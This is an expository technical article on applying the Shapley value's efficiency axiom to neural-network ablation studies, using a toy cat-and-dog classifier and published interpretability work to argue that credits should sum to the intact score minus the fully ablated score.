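# The Shapley efficiency axiom when a fully ablated network has no meaningful output

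## Dividing a network's score among its components

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants who produced it. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, where the participants are parts of the network and the joint result is a measure of how well the network does its task. Each part gets a number, its credit. The efficiency axiom, one of the conditions that define the Shapley value, requires the credits to add up to the score of the intact network minus the score of the network with every part removed. That second score is often hard to interpret, because a network with every part removed usually still produces an output that gets a score, even though the network no longer performs the task.

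### A classifier with three neurons

Suppose a small network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It has three hidden neurons, A, B and C, between its input and output, and its test set has 50 photographs of each animal. Each neuron is a component, a part that an experimenter can remove by itself. In other studies the components are filters, connections, attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) or experts (subnetworks among which a larger model chooses). Removing a component is called ablation, or lesioning in the neuroscience literature, and involves disabling it, for instance by holding its output at zero or at its average, and running the rest of the network as before.

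The components left intact form a coalition, S. The score function v(S) is the performance of the network when only the components in S are intact, so v(N) is the score of the whole network and v(∅) is the score of the empty coalition, with every component ablated. Suppose that A and B are duplicates, both sensitive to the shape of the ears, and that C picks up something about the muzzle which sharpens the decision but is too weak to change any answer alone. Three components make eight coalitions, and these are their (made-up) accuracies in per cent:

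- v(∅) = 50 and v({C}) = 50
- v({A}) = v({B}) = v({A, B}) = 80
- v({A, C}) = v({B, C}) = v(N) = 92

With all three neurons at zero, the output layer receives the same input for every photograph, so it always gives the same answer. If that answer is "cat", it is right for the 50 photographs of cats, which explains the 50 at the top.

How much of the 92 does C deserve? Restoring C to a network that already has A raises the score from 80 to 92. Restoring C to the empty coalition raises it by nothing. Each of these differences, v(S with i) − v(S), is a marginal contribution of component i, and a component generally has as many of them as there are coalitions to join. The Shapley value averages them in a particular way. Start from the empty coalition, restore the components one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes as each comes back. Do this for every possible order and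 average. For n components,

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and Pᵢ is the set of components that come before i in the order at hand. With three neurons there are six orders.

| Order of restoration | A adds | B adds | C adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 12 | 42 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 12 | 42 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
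| C, A, B | 42 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17 | 17 | 8 | 42 |

An equivalent formula sums over coalitions instead of orders. A coalition of s components is exactly the set that precedes i in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orders, so i's marginal contribution to that coalition has weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. With three components, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Very small and very large coalitions therefore each get more weight than mid-sized ones, which are more numerous.

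### Four axioms and a cancelling sum

Shapley started from conditions that a fair division should meet and showed that only one rule, the average, meets them all. The usual modern version has four conditions, which can be stated in terms of networks.

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅). In the cat-and-dog classifier they add up to 92 − 50 = 42 points.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same marginal contributions to every coalition get the same credit, as the duplicates A and B do.
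- Null player: a component whose presence never changes the score of any coalition gets zero. A fourth neuron with all its outgoing weights at zero would be such a null component.
- Additivity: if one score function is the sum of two others, the credits under it are the sums of the credits under the two. Count the correct answers on cats and on dogs separately, and A's credits from the two counts add up to its credit for the whole test.

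The economist Roberto Serrano, in *Cooperative Games* (2007), finds this result surprising because hardly anything in the axioms suggests marginal contributions, yet they produce an average of marginal contributions. Serrano also regards additivity as the axiom least related to fairness. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, kept symmetry and efficiency but replaced additivity and the null-player condition with a single requirement, and arrived at the same rule. The requirement is that a player's share must not fall when the player's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same. Without efficiency, Shapley's other three axioms allow further rules, including the semivalues, which weight coalitions differently.

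That the Shapley value satisfies efficiency takes only a line or two to prove. Take the order A, C, B and write out what each neuron adds:

[v({A}) − v(∅)] + [v({A, C}) − v({A})] + [v(N) − v({A, C})].

The scores v({A}) and v({A, C}) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave v(N) − v(∅). The same happens with any number of components. If Sₖ is the coalition after k restorations, the sum of v(Sₖ) − v(Sₖ₋₁) from k = 1 to n reduces to v(Sₙ) − v(S₀), which is v(N) − v(∅). Every order gives this same sum, which is why the last column of the table never changes. Each component's credit is its average contribution over the orders, so the credits also sum to v(N) − v(∅).

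This proof requires only that v assign a number to each coalition, even if the numbers are random. It does not assume that extra components help, that v(∅) is zero, or that a partly ablated network produces sensible answers. Efficiency therefore holds for any network scored this way, but that does not establish that the total is worth caring about.

### A payoff that somebody receives

The total needed no defence in the setting for which Shapley devised the rule. Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953), which introduced the rule, opens with the problem of what having to play a given game is worth to a player. Shapley adopts several assumptions from von Neumann and Morgenstern's game theory, including that players cooperate and that utility is objective and transferable. Transferable utility behaves like money, in that a unit taken from one player can go to another. Serrano accordingly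 describes a coalition's worth as the surplus, in money or in power, available to it, and explains efficiency as the condition that the players together get all of the full group's surplus.

One of Serrano's examples is a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a bill. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. A coalition that can pass the bill is worth 1, and any other is worth 0. Suppose the parties enter the chamber in random order. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it comes in third or fourth, which happens a third of the time, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The small parties get 2/15 each, and the six values add up to 1. An empty chamber can't pass a bill, so its value is known to be 0 without any investigation.

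Game theorists build this last point into their definitions. Young defines a game as a function on sets of players that gives the empty set the value zero, and Serrano applies the word "coalition" only to non-empty sets. The convention v(∅) = 0 lets them write the efficiency axiom as "the shares add up to v(N)", with no subtraction. It also keeps the axioms consistent. If a network scores 50 whatever one ablates, all its components are null, so each gets zero and the credits add up to zero. But efficiency in this form requires them to add up to v(N), which is 50. The two conditions contradict each other unless v(∅) is zero or one subtracts it from v(N). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms for Shapley's own version. One of them covers both efficiency and the null-player condition, so the contradiction would arise within that single axiom.

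When partners divide a profit, their shares must add up to the total, because a smaller sum leaves some money undistributed and a larger one cannot be paid. This reason does not apply to accuracy. Neuron A does not receive its 17 points and cannot transfer any of them to C, so the credits of A, B and C could add up to 30 or to 60 without creating a surplus or a shortfall. Someone may still want them to add up to 42, for instance in order to read each credit as a part of the network's performance, but that preference about how to describe the network needs its own argument.

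Zero also means something different for accuracy than for money. A payoff of zero means that no money was earned, but a network that cannot distinguish cats from dogs scores about 50% on the cat-and-dog test. To score zero, a network would have to label every photograph wrongly, which it can do only by distinguishing cats from dogs perfectly and swapping the labels.

Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, met these difficulties when they used Shapley values to decide which neurons to prune from a network. They took neurons as players and accuracy as the measure m, and set v(S) = m(S) − m(∅) so that v(∅) = 0, as the convention requires. They also noted that accuracy is not superadditive. A game is superadditive when two separate coalitions never lose by merging, meaning that v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T). In the cat-and-dog classifier, A and B each gain 30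 points over the empty coalition on their own, but together they still gain only 30. Stier and colleagues conclude that they cannot rely on Shapley's derivation of efficiency, symmetry and additivity, which he gave for superadditive games. This seems too pessimistic, since the telescoping sum works for any score function. But the word "efficiency" does lose its economic sense. Serrano points out that the name fits only superadditive games, because in others the players might earn more in total by splitting into smaller groups. Stier and colleagues also observe that the full network need not have the highest score of all the coalitions.

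### From single lesions to all combinations

The Shapley value reached neural networks through neuroscience. For well over a century, researchers' standard way to learn what a brain region does has been to see what goes wrong when it is damaged, usually one region at a time. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) proposed computing each element's Shapley value from data on many combinations of lesions instead, a method they called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The intact elements are the coalition, and the performance of the damaged system is its worth. They tested the method on a model of a neurophysiological system and on data from experiments that reversibly switch off brain tissue. In a companion paper, *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004), Keinan, Kaufman and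 others applied it to spatial attention in cats.

Single lesions give a misleading picture of the classifier. Ablating either A or B alone leaves the score at 92, because the other does the same job. Ablating C alone lowers the score by 12 points. A researcher who used only single lesions would conclude that C is the only neuron that matters. But C adds nothing to the score when A and B are both ablated, and its Shapley value is less than half of A's or B's.

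Redundancy hides contributions, and interactions between elements can also make an element look necessary when it is not. In the Sprague effect, known from neuroscience, a lesion in one region disrupts a behaviour and a second lesion elsewhere partly or wholly restores it. The first lesion alone would suggest that the region is necessary. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found a comparable pattern in a small network they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but silencing the whole neuron, which removes all its connections, did almost no damage. Apparently the neuron disrupts the network when it stays active without its self-connection. When Fakhar and Hilgetag ablated elements in combination and computed Shapley values, this neuron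 was the most influential in the network.

Twenty components already form more than a million coalitions, so Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged over 1,000 random orders instead. An earlier paper, *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), had introduced variants of the method for larger systems and tested them on the controllers of simulated foraging agents, with up to 100 neural elements. The method is still used to study both brains and artificial networks. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it to the lesions of 272 patients, and Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) use it in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* to trace how single units contribute to each pixel, word fragment or class score a network outputs.

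Single lesions did have the advantage of comparing the intact network with networks that lack one part, most of which still do their job. An average over all orders includes every degree of damage. Each order begins with the empty coalition, so v(∅) affects every component's credit and the total. No stroke patient has lost the entire brain, but removing every component of an artificial network and scoring the result takes seconds. The cat-and-dog classifier then scores 50, the share of cats in the test set, and would have scored 70 if 70 of the photographs had shown cats. A network can thus have a score without meaningful output, and it is then an open question what v(N) − v(∅) measures and why the credits should add up to it.

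## What the credits add up to when the empty network still has a score

Papers that apply the Shapley value to neural networks state the efficiency axiom in two ways. In some, the credits add up to v(N), the intact network's score. In others, they add up to v(N) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the score with every component ablated. For the cat-and-dog classifier, these totals are 92 and 42. The two versions are equivalent in game theory, where v(∅) is zero by convention. When the fully ablated network has a nonzero score, they differ, and the first version contradicts the rest of Shapley's conditions.

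### Where a constant score leads

The contradiction is plainest in a network that scores 50 whatever one ablates, where the shorter version of efficiency makes null components share 50 points. The same error arises in any network with a non-zero v(∅), because its score is a constant plus a gain. For the classifier, v(S) = 50 + w(S), where w(S) is the gain over the empty coalition. By additivity, a neuron's credit under v is its credit under the constant 50 plus its credit under w. The constant gives every neuron zero, so the credits under v and w are the same. Since w(∅) is zero, the credits under w sum to w(N), which is 42, under both versions of efficiency. The credits under v must then also sum to 42, so the shorter version is wrong by exactly v(∅).

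Error rates lead to the same conclusion. The classifier gets 8% of cases wrong when intact and 50% when fully ablated. Accuracy and error always add up to 100, so each neuron's error credit must be the negative of its accuracy credit. The error credits are therefore −17 for A, −17 for B and −8 for C, which sum to 8 − 50 = −42, as the longer version requires. Under the shorter version, the accuracy credits would sum to 92 and the error credits to 8, which is impossible if they are negatives of each other.

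A rule can satisfy the shorter version if it gives up the null-player axiom. The simplest such rule adds an equal share of v(∅), that is v(∅)/n, to every Shapley value. A and B would then get 33.7 points each and C would get 24.7, for a total of 92. A dead neuron added to the network would get 12.5 points despite contributing nothing, and A, B and C would each lose about 4. This seems undesirable, but computing Shapley values with v(∅) entered as zero instead of its real value gives exactly these credits. The empty coalition has weight 1/n in every component's average, so lowering its score by 50 raises every credit by 50/n.

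### A missing term in print

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the method to image classifiers with thousands of filters. Their stated problem is to divide V(N) among the network's neurons so that the credits sum to V(N). They list three desirable properties, the null-player, symmetry and additivity axioms, and state that only the Shapley formula has all three. This is incorrect as stated, because doubling every Shapley value gives credits that also have all three. Only a requirement on the sum can rule out the doubled credits. Their problem statement includes such a requirement, but their formula gives credits that sum to V(N) − V(∅) instead.

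The proof of uniqueness in the paper's appendix, which Ghorbani and Zou adapt from Shapley's, shows how the term gets lost. The idea is to build any score function out of very simple ones. For each set R of neurons, let w_R(S) be 1 if the coalition S contains all of R, and 0 otherwise. Under w_R, the neurons outside R are null and those inside R are interchangeable. The rule has to divide w_R(N) = 1 among the neurons, so each member of R gets 1/|R| and the others get nothing. This step already uses efficiency, although the proof announces only the three properties. Next, the proof writes V as a weighted sum of the simple functions, with weights

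c_R = Σ (−1)^(|R| − |T|) V(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of R. By additivity, a neuron then gets c_R/|R| from every set R that it belongs to. For the cat-and-dog classifier the calculation looks like this.

| Set R | Weight c_R | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 50 | – | – | – |
| {A} | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| {B} | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| {C} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B} | −30 | −15 | −15 | 0 |
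| {A, C} | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| {B, C} | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| {A, B, C} | −12 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Sum | 92 | 17 | 17 | 8 |

The weights add up to 92 but the credits add up to only 42, and the difference is the top row's weight, V(∅). Every coalition contains the empty set, so w_∅ is the constant-score game, with a score of 1 for every coalition. Ghorbani and Zou include the empty set when they write V as a weighted sum. But a share of 1/|R| is undefined for a set without members, and the next line of the proof sums only over sets that contain the neuron in question, so the constant drops out without comment. The proof therefore reaches the correct formula. It would be sound if it listed efficiency among its properties and subtracted V(∅) from V(N) in that property. The paper's computed credits would not change, but readers could no longer treat them as parts of V(N).

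The shorter version is still in use. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) computes credits to decide which filters to freeze when a network moves on to a new task, so that it does not forget the old one. The paper lists efficiency as an axiom but writes the sum of the credits as the full network's score. It calls the score of the empty coalition, in which every filter outputs its average response, a "well-defined baseline", but leaves that score out of the axiom. Formally, this is worse than omitting efficiency, because the three properties from 2020 allow too many rules, while these four axioms allow none unless the reference score is zero. In practice it does little harm, because the method uses the credits only to pick the highest-ranked filters, and the ranking does not depend on the stated sum.

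In *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024) rank the nodes within a layer and correctly state that the credits sum to the difference between the accuracy with all the nodes and the accuracy with none. Their worked example has three nodes, an accuracy of 90% with all of them and 10% with none, and credits of 25, 25 and 30.3. The credits should sum to 80 but sum to 80.3, so the last one is probably a slip for 30, unless the accuracies are rounded. Knowing that the total should be 80 makes this discrepancy easy to spot, whereas a reader who expected 90 would look for ten points that aren't missing. But when Adamczewski and colleagues explain marginal contributions, they equate what the first node adds with the score of that node alone, which is true only if the empty coalition scores zero. Calculated that way, each credit in their example would be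 3.3 points higher and the total would be 90.

Software has the same ambiguity. Fakhar and Dixit maintain msapy, a Python package that computes Shapley values from the scores of lesioned systems, including the fully lesioned one. According to the description in msapy's *Get shapley table*, the first component to be restored contributes its own score, with nothing subtracted. The code on the same page does subtract the fully lesioned system's score, so the credits sum to the difference between the intact and fully lesioned scores. In another example on the page, which measures how well connected a graph is, the user's function is hardcoded to return 0.0 when every node is gone. That is reasonable for a graph without nodes, but doing the same for a classifier would add v(∅)/n points to every component's credit, including those that contribute nothing.

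Toy examples won't show the problem. In msapy's *Getting Started*, four elements add 50, 100, 200 and −30 units to a system's activity, with a little noise, and their computed credits are 50.5, 99.9, 199.6 and −30.1. These credits sum to about 320, the activity of the intact system. Both versions of the axiom give the same answer here because the activity is zero when every element is removed.

### Four possible zeros for an arcade game

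The choice of version greatly affects how one reads the Space Invaders study by Fakhar and Hilgetag. The player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress data, reduced each frame of the game to six numbers. The controller received two frames at a time, or twelve inputs, because a single frame does not show which way a shot is travelling. Fakhar and Hilgetag produced the controller with an evolutionary algorithm that adds and removes neurons and connections and adjusts the connections' strengths. They ran it 32 times and kept the best result, which had 19 neurons, including one output for each of the six possible actions, and 51 active connections.

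The intact controller scored 337 points on average. A human player gets about 1,652, so it was no expert, but it beat all three controls:

- an algorithm that chose actions at random scored 148;
- the same controller, fed random numbers in place of the game, scored 175;
- the controller with its connection weights shuffled scored 129.

Lesioning a connection stopped it from passing on any signal, and lesioning a neuron did this to all its connections. These lesions showed why one neuron's self-connection mattered more than the neuron itself. The neuron is the output for "no action". One input excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection made the controller choose "no action" so often that it more or less froze. Cutting the exciting input as well restored normal play. The self-connection therefore got a high Shapley value and the exciting input a large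 negative one.

Fakhar and Hilgetag write that the credits sum to the intact network's performance, 337, a property they call additivity. They conclude that an element with a Shapley value of 80 accounts for 23% of that performance. This holds only if the controller scores zero when every element is lesioned. If it scores as much as one of the controls, the share is quite different.

| Assumed score of the fully lesioned controller | Sum of the credits | A credit of 80 as a share |
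|---|---|---|
| 0 | 337 | 24% |
| 129, as with shuffled weights | 208 | 38% |
| 148, as with random actions | 189 | 42% |
| 175, as with noise for input | 162 | 49% |

But none of the controls is the fully lesioned controller. The noise-fed and shuffled networks still have all 51 connections, and the random player is not a network. With every connection cut, the six output neurons receive no input. Presumably each then holds a constant value that depends on its own settings, and the controller picks the same action in every frame. If that action is "no action", it never shoots and scores zero, but if the action is to fire, it will hit some aliens from wherever it is standing. So v(∅) may depend on which output neuron happens to have the highest resting value.

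The article does not give this score, but it can't be hard to find. Every sampled order begins with the empty coalition, so Fakhar and Hilgetag needed a value for it to compute any credit, and they have released their code and data. Anyone with the full list of credits could also recover the score by subtracting their sum from 337.

The article itself gives some indirect evidence for the difference form of the axiom. As a check, Fakhar and Hilgetag repeated the whole analysis on the noise-fed controller and found that no connection was important. They had expected this, reasoning that a blinded network has the same baseline score on average. Their check is an experimental version of a constant-score game, and their reasoning fits the difference form but not a sum of 175. The check does not strictly rule out that sum, though, because 175 points spread evenly over 51 connections would be only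 3.4 each, which might escape notice.

The check may also let us estimate the missing v(∅). Once every connection is cut, whether the inputs carry noise or the game no longer matters, so the blinded and sighted controllers have the same v(∅). If the blinded controller scores about 175 no matter which connections we cut, then v(∅) is also about 175. The sighted controller's credits would then sum to about 162, and a credit of 80 would be nearly half the total. This estimate of v(∅) is a guess based on an average and a null result, but it is better supported than zero.

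### What the leftover score measures

A fully ablated classifier usually gives the same answer for every input rather than guessing at random. Its score, v(∅), is still commonly called chance performance, and on a balanced test the number is about right. In msapy's *MSA on PyTorch Network trained on MNIST*, a network with 32 hidden neurons classifies handwritten digits with 95.8% accuracy. The code ablates hidden neurons by setting them to zero and leaves the output layer unchanged, including its biases, the constants added to its outputs. With all 32 neurons at zero, the biases alone determine the output, so the network predicts the same digit for every image. The test batch of 1,024 images has about 100 of each digit, so the score is about 10%, and the credits sum to about 86 percentage points.

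When each class is scored separately, the credit totals depend on whether the ablated network repeats one answer or guesses at random. Suppose the intact cat-and-dog classifier recognises 46 of the 50 cats and 46 of the 50 dogs. Fully ablated, it calls everything a cat, so it gets all 50 cats right and no dogs. If only the dogs count, the neurons' credits sum to 46. If only the cats count, they sum to 46 − 50 = −4. In a sense the neurons do make the network worse at recognising cats, since a network that calls everything a cat never misses one. If the ablated network guessed at random instead, it would get about 25 of each right, and the credits would sum to 21 for each class. The overall total is 42 either way. Ghorbani and Zou also compute credits for single ImageNet classes. If the ablated network repeats a single answer there, it names only one of the 1,000 classes, so v(∅) is zero for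 all the others and the two versions of the axiom agree.

The total can also be negative for a whole test set, as Adamczewski and colleagues point out. Suppose a network screens 100 people for a disease that one of them has. It finds the sick person but raises three false alarms, so it is right 97 times. With every component ablated, it calls everyone healthy and is right 99 times. The credits then sum to −2, although only the intact network is useful. The problem here is the use of accuracy as the measure. If we instead average the accuracy on sick people and the accuracy on healthy people, the intact network scores 98.5, the ablated one scores 50, and the credits sum to 48.5.

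In other cases, v(∅) reflects useful computation by parts of the network that the experimenter never ablated. Adamczewski and colleagues treat each layer as a separate game, so their empty coalition is a network with one layer missing. They describe this network as having random performance, which is probably true for a plain stack of layers but may not be for the ResNets they also prune. A ResNet has shortcuts that carry the signal around blocks of layers, so it can keep working without a layer inside a block. If it scores 70 without the layer and 90 with it, the credits of the layer's nodes add up to 20 points. This total is easy to interpret because both scores come from networks that do the task.

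A part that is never ablated can also be essential to the intact network without affecting v(∅). Fakhar and Hilgetag never lesioned their autoencoder. A controller with all its connections cut cannot use the compressed frames, so removing the autoencoder as well would not change its score. But the intact controller needs those frames to score above the 175 points it gets from noise. Counting the autoencoder as a 52nd component would leave the sum of the credits unchanged but shift some credit from the connections to the autoencoder.

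### Crediting components only with what they add

The best argument for subtracting v(∅) is that components should get credit only for what they add. The fully ablated cat-and-dog classifier labels 50 photographs correctly because its output layer always answers "cat" and the test set contains 50 cats. Neurons A, B and C have no part in either. Suppose the experimenter adds 20 photographs that a lookup table labels correctly without using the network. Every coalition's score, including the empty one's, rises by 20. The difference between the intact and empty scores stays at 42, as it should, since the neurons have done nothing new. But the intact score rises from 92 to 112, and the shorter version would credit the neurons with the lookup table's 20 points.

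I think this decides between the two versions, but it assumes that the fully ablated network shows what adding nothing means.

The gender classifier of Ghorbani and Zou shows why that is doubtful. Intact, it classifies 98.0% of the test faces correctly, and the test set is split 60/40 between the two classes. As they removed filters, accuracy fell to 60% and then dropped sharply to 40%, which they attribute to the class imbalance. Apparently the broken network switched from always naming the more common class to always naming the rarer one, and could not tell them apart in either case. Yet the filters have added 38 points if the fully ablated network names the more common class, and 58 if it names the rarer one.

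## Choosing the state that counts as having every component removed

When a classifier's filters are removed, the class it keeps predicting can depend on what the experimenter puts in their place. Later layers need a number from every component, so an ablation has to replace the component's output with something. A party that stays away from parliament simply casts no votes, but *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of which parts of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) produce a given prediction, points out that a transformer's components have no such null value. Experimenters have to choose one, and that choice also determines v(∅).

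### Seven candidates

Suppose the test set of the cat-and-dog classifier contains 70 cats and 30 dogs, so that the two possible default answers get different scores. The intact network still labels 92 of the 100 photographs correctly. It labels 4 cats as dogs and 4 dogs as cats, so it answers "cat" 70 times.

Zero ablation treats a component as absent by holding its output at zero, which suits an engineer who wants to delete the component permanently. With every component ablated, the classifier gives the same answer for every photograph and scores 70 or 30, depending on which answer its biases favour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is not a neutral value. A neuron that outputs roughly 5 for every photograph carries no information about the animal, but later layers have adjusted to that value, so setting it to zero may do a lot of damage.

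Mean ablation instead replaces a component's output with its average over some set of inputs. Ghorbani and Zou chose it for their filters. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. Under mean ablation, an "absent" component is one that no longer responds to the input, so the neuron that always outputs 5 becomes a null component. The fully ablated classifier again gives the same answer for every input, though not necessarily the answer it gives under zero ablation. The experimenter also has to decide which inputs to average over, since the average over all photographs may differ from the average over, say, photographs of puppies.

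With resampling, an ablated component takes the value it had on another, randomly chosen input. An "absent" component therefore carries no information about the current input but otherwise behaves normally. If all three neurons copy their values from the same other photograph, the fully ablated network gives its normal output for that photograph instead of the real one. It answers "cat" 70% of the time whatever the real photograph shows, so it is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If each neuron copies from a different photograph, the combination of values may not correspond to any animal.

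Some experimenters choose the other input to contrast with the original in one respect. A much-studied test gives a language model the words "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it should complete with "John". The contrasting prompt is the same sentence with different names, and ablated components take their values from it. These components still carry information about the grammar and the store, so "absent" means lacking only the information about who is there. The fully ablated model completes the contrasting prompt. If we pair each photograph in the animal test with one of the other species, the fully ablated classifier is right only when the intact one would misclassify the paired photograph, which happens in about 11 cases out of 100. Its reference score is therefore far below chance, and the credits include points for overturning a wrong answer.

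The same thing happens with real models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which ranks the parts of language models by how much of the output they account for, reports a baseline accuracy of 0 when the removed parts take values from a contrasting input and about 0.5 when they are set to zero. For a model that scores 1 when intact, the credits would sum to 1 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second.

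In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) define optimal ablation as replacing a component with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the intact model's. They find this constant by gradient descent. "Absent" then means replaced by the best substitute that does not depend on the input. When every component is ablated and the constants are fitted together, the classifier gives its best single answer, "cat", for every input and scores 70.

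With a suitable score, this choice gives the efficiency total an exact meaning. Li and Janson measure the gap between two sets of predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the intact network assigns probabilities pₓ to the answers for input x, and the ablated one always assigns q, the average gap is the mean of Σ pₓ log(pₓ/q). The best q is the average of all the pₓ, and the gap that remains is

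H(average of pₓ) − average of H(pₓ),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This difference is the mutual information between the input and the network's answer. Since the intact network has no gap from itself, the credits sum to the amount of information that its answers carry about the input, provided that the network can produce the best q at all. A classifier that is always certain and says "cat" 70 times in 100 has a total of 0.88 bits.

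The fully ablated state could also be the network before training. Ablating a component would then mean resetting its weights to their random starting values, and the total would be what training added to the score. This choice is attractive if the question is what a component learned. The untrained classifier's answers presumably have nothing to do with the animal, so it scores somewhere between 30 and 70, and a different random start would give a different score. Averaging over several starts would help with this variation, but trained components in partly ablated networks would still receive signals from untrained ones.

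The last candidate is the best constant predictor, which involves no network. It always predicts the most common label and scores 70. It is an excellent benchmark, but using its score as v(∅) is risky if the values for the other coalitions come from real ablations. Suppose the zeroed network outputs "dog" and scores 30, but the experimenter enters 70 for the empty coalition. As with a hardcoded zero, the error would spread to every component, and a dead neuron added to A, B and C would get a credit of −10.

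| Reference state | What the fully ablated classifier does | Reference score | Sum of the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | gives the answer its biases favour | 70 or 30 | 22 or 62 |
| Mean | gives one answer, based on average activations | 70 or 30 | 22 or 62 |
| Resampled from one photograph | classifies a random other photograph | 58 | 34 |
| Contrasting photograph | classifies an animal of the other species | 11 | 81 |
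| Fitted constants | gives the best single answer | 70 | 22 |
| Untrained network | gives answers unrelated to the animal | 30 to 70 | 22 to 62 |
| Best constant predictor | says "cat" (no network involved) | 70 | 22 |

If the test had 50 cats and 50 dogs, every row except the contrasting photograph would have a reference score of about 50. The choice of reference state therefore hardly affects the total credit on a balanced test scored by accuracy. It can still change the scores of coalitions with only some components removed, and so change how much credit each component gets.

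### What remains of three real networks

Dixit and colleagues compute credits for a classifier of handwritten digits, a large language model and a generator of faces. They state efficiency in its shorter form and don't show what any of the three networks outputs when all the players are removed. Those outputs can mostly be inferred from the networks' designs.

In the digit classifier they set neurons to zero, so with none left it always picks the same digit. They also compute credits for the logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives to each class before it picks the highest. For logits the effect of the reference state is easy to calculate. Take a network with one hidden layer, like the 32-neuron example in msapy. Its logit for digit k on image x is

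zₖ(x) = bₖ + Σ wₖᵢ hᵢ(x),

where bₖ is the bias, hᵢ(x) is the output of neuron i and wₖᵢ is the weight that connects it to digit k. Restoring neuron i after zero ablation adds wₖᵢhᵢ(x) whichever other neurons are present, so that is its Shapley value, and the credits sum to zₖ(x) − bₖ. Under mean ablation, the neuron's credit is wₖᵢ times the difference between hᵢ(x) and the neuron's average output, and the credits sum to the logit minus its average over all images. A neuron with a weight of 3 that puts out 2.1 for this image and 2.0 on average gets 6.3 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Both numbers are correct. The first includes what the neuron does for every image, and the second covers only what it does for this one.

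The language model is Mixtral-8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts and a small router that sends every word fragment to two of them. The 256 experts are the players. Removing them all leaves the attention heads and the layers that turn text into numbers and back. Unlike the digit classifier, this remnant can give different outputs for different prompts, although it would probably write nonsense because the attention heads were trained with experts between them. The credits sum to the difference between the full model and this remnant, so an expert's credit is a share of what the experts add to the rest of the model.

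Excluding an expert also differs from setting its output to zero. If the router chooses among the remaining experts, they process the tokens that the excluded expert would have processed. Once a layer has no experts left, the programmer must decide what the layer does. The natural choice is to let it add nothing, in which case only the removal of a layer's last expert amounts to zero ablation.

The face generator outputs an image, so v(∅) is an image too. The generator is a DCGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture through successive layers of filters. The last layer has three filters, for red, green and blue. Dixit and colleagues remove filters by setting them to zero. In the standard DCGAN design, a final function maps each colour value into the range from −1 (dark) to 1 (bright) and leaves zero unchanged. With all filters set to zero, including the last three,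 every pixel should therefore be 0 in all three colours, which makes the image a plain mid-grey square. If the last three filters stayed intact, the image would more likely be a faint texture that is the same for every list of random numbers.

So the credits for a pixel sum to its brightness relative to mid-grey. They sum to nearly 1 for a white tooth and nearly −1 for black hair, though the network has to do as much to produce the hair as the tooth. Because mid-grey is zero on this scale, the two versions of the efficiency axiom agree. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, v(∅) is 127.5 for the same pictures, so the shorter version fails. Under mean ablation, with each of the last three filters keeping its average value at every position, the fully ablated generator would show something like a blurred average face, and the credits would describe how one face differs from it.

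### Small lesions and large ones

Many papers check whether their results depend on the replacement value, and most report that they don't. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, zeroing the five attention heads that matter most for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on word problems by 40.6%, and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3%. On plain arithmetic, the losses were 60.2% and 55.4%. The results varied by four to nine points between samples of the data, so these differences mean little. Ablating five random heads lowered performance on word problems by only about 6%. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, into 24 groups of components and finds that the same group matters most for recalling facts under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping between inputs.

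Agreement between zero and mean ablation is weak evidence that the choice between them doesn't matter if the model's mean activations are already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in each of many grammatical phenomena, first with zeros and then with means. The drops in performance under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 for Gemma, and 0.541 for GPT-2. The models with near-perfect agreement had mean activations within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two ablations were nearly the same, while GPT-2's means are often well away from zero.

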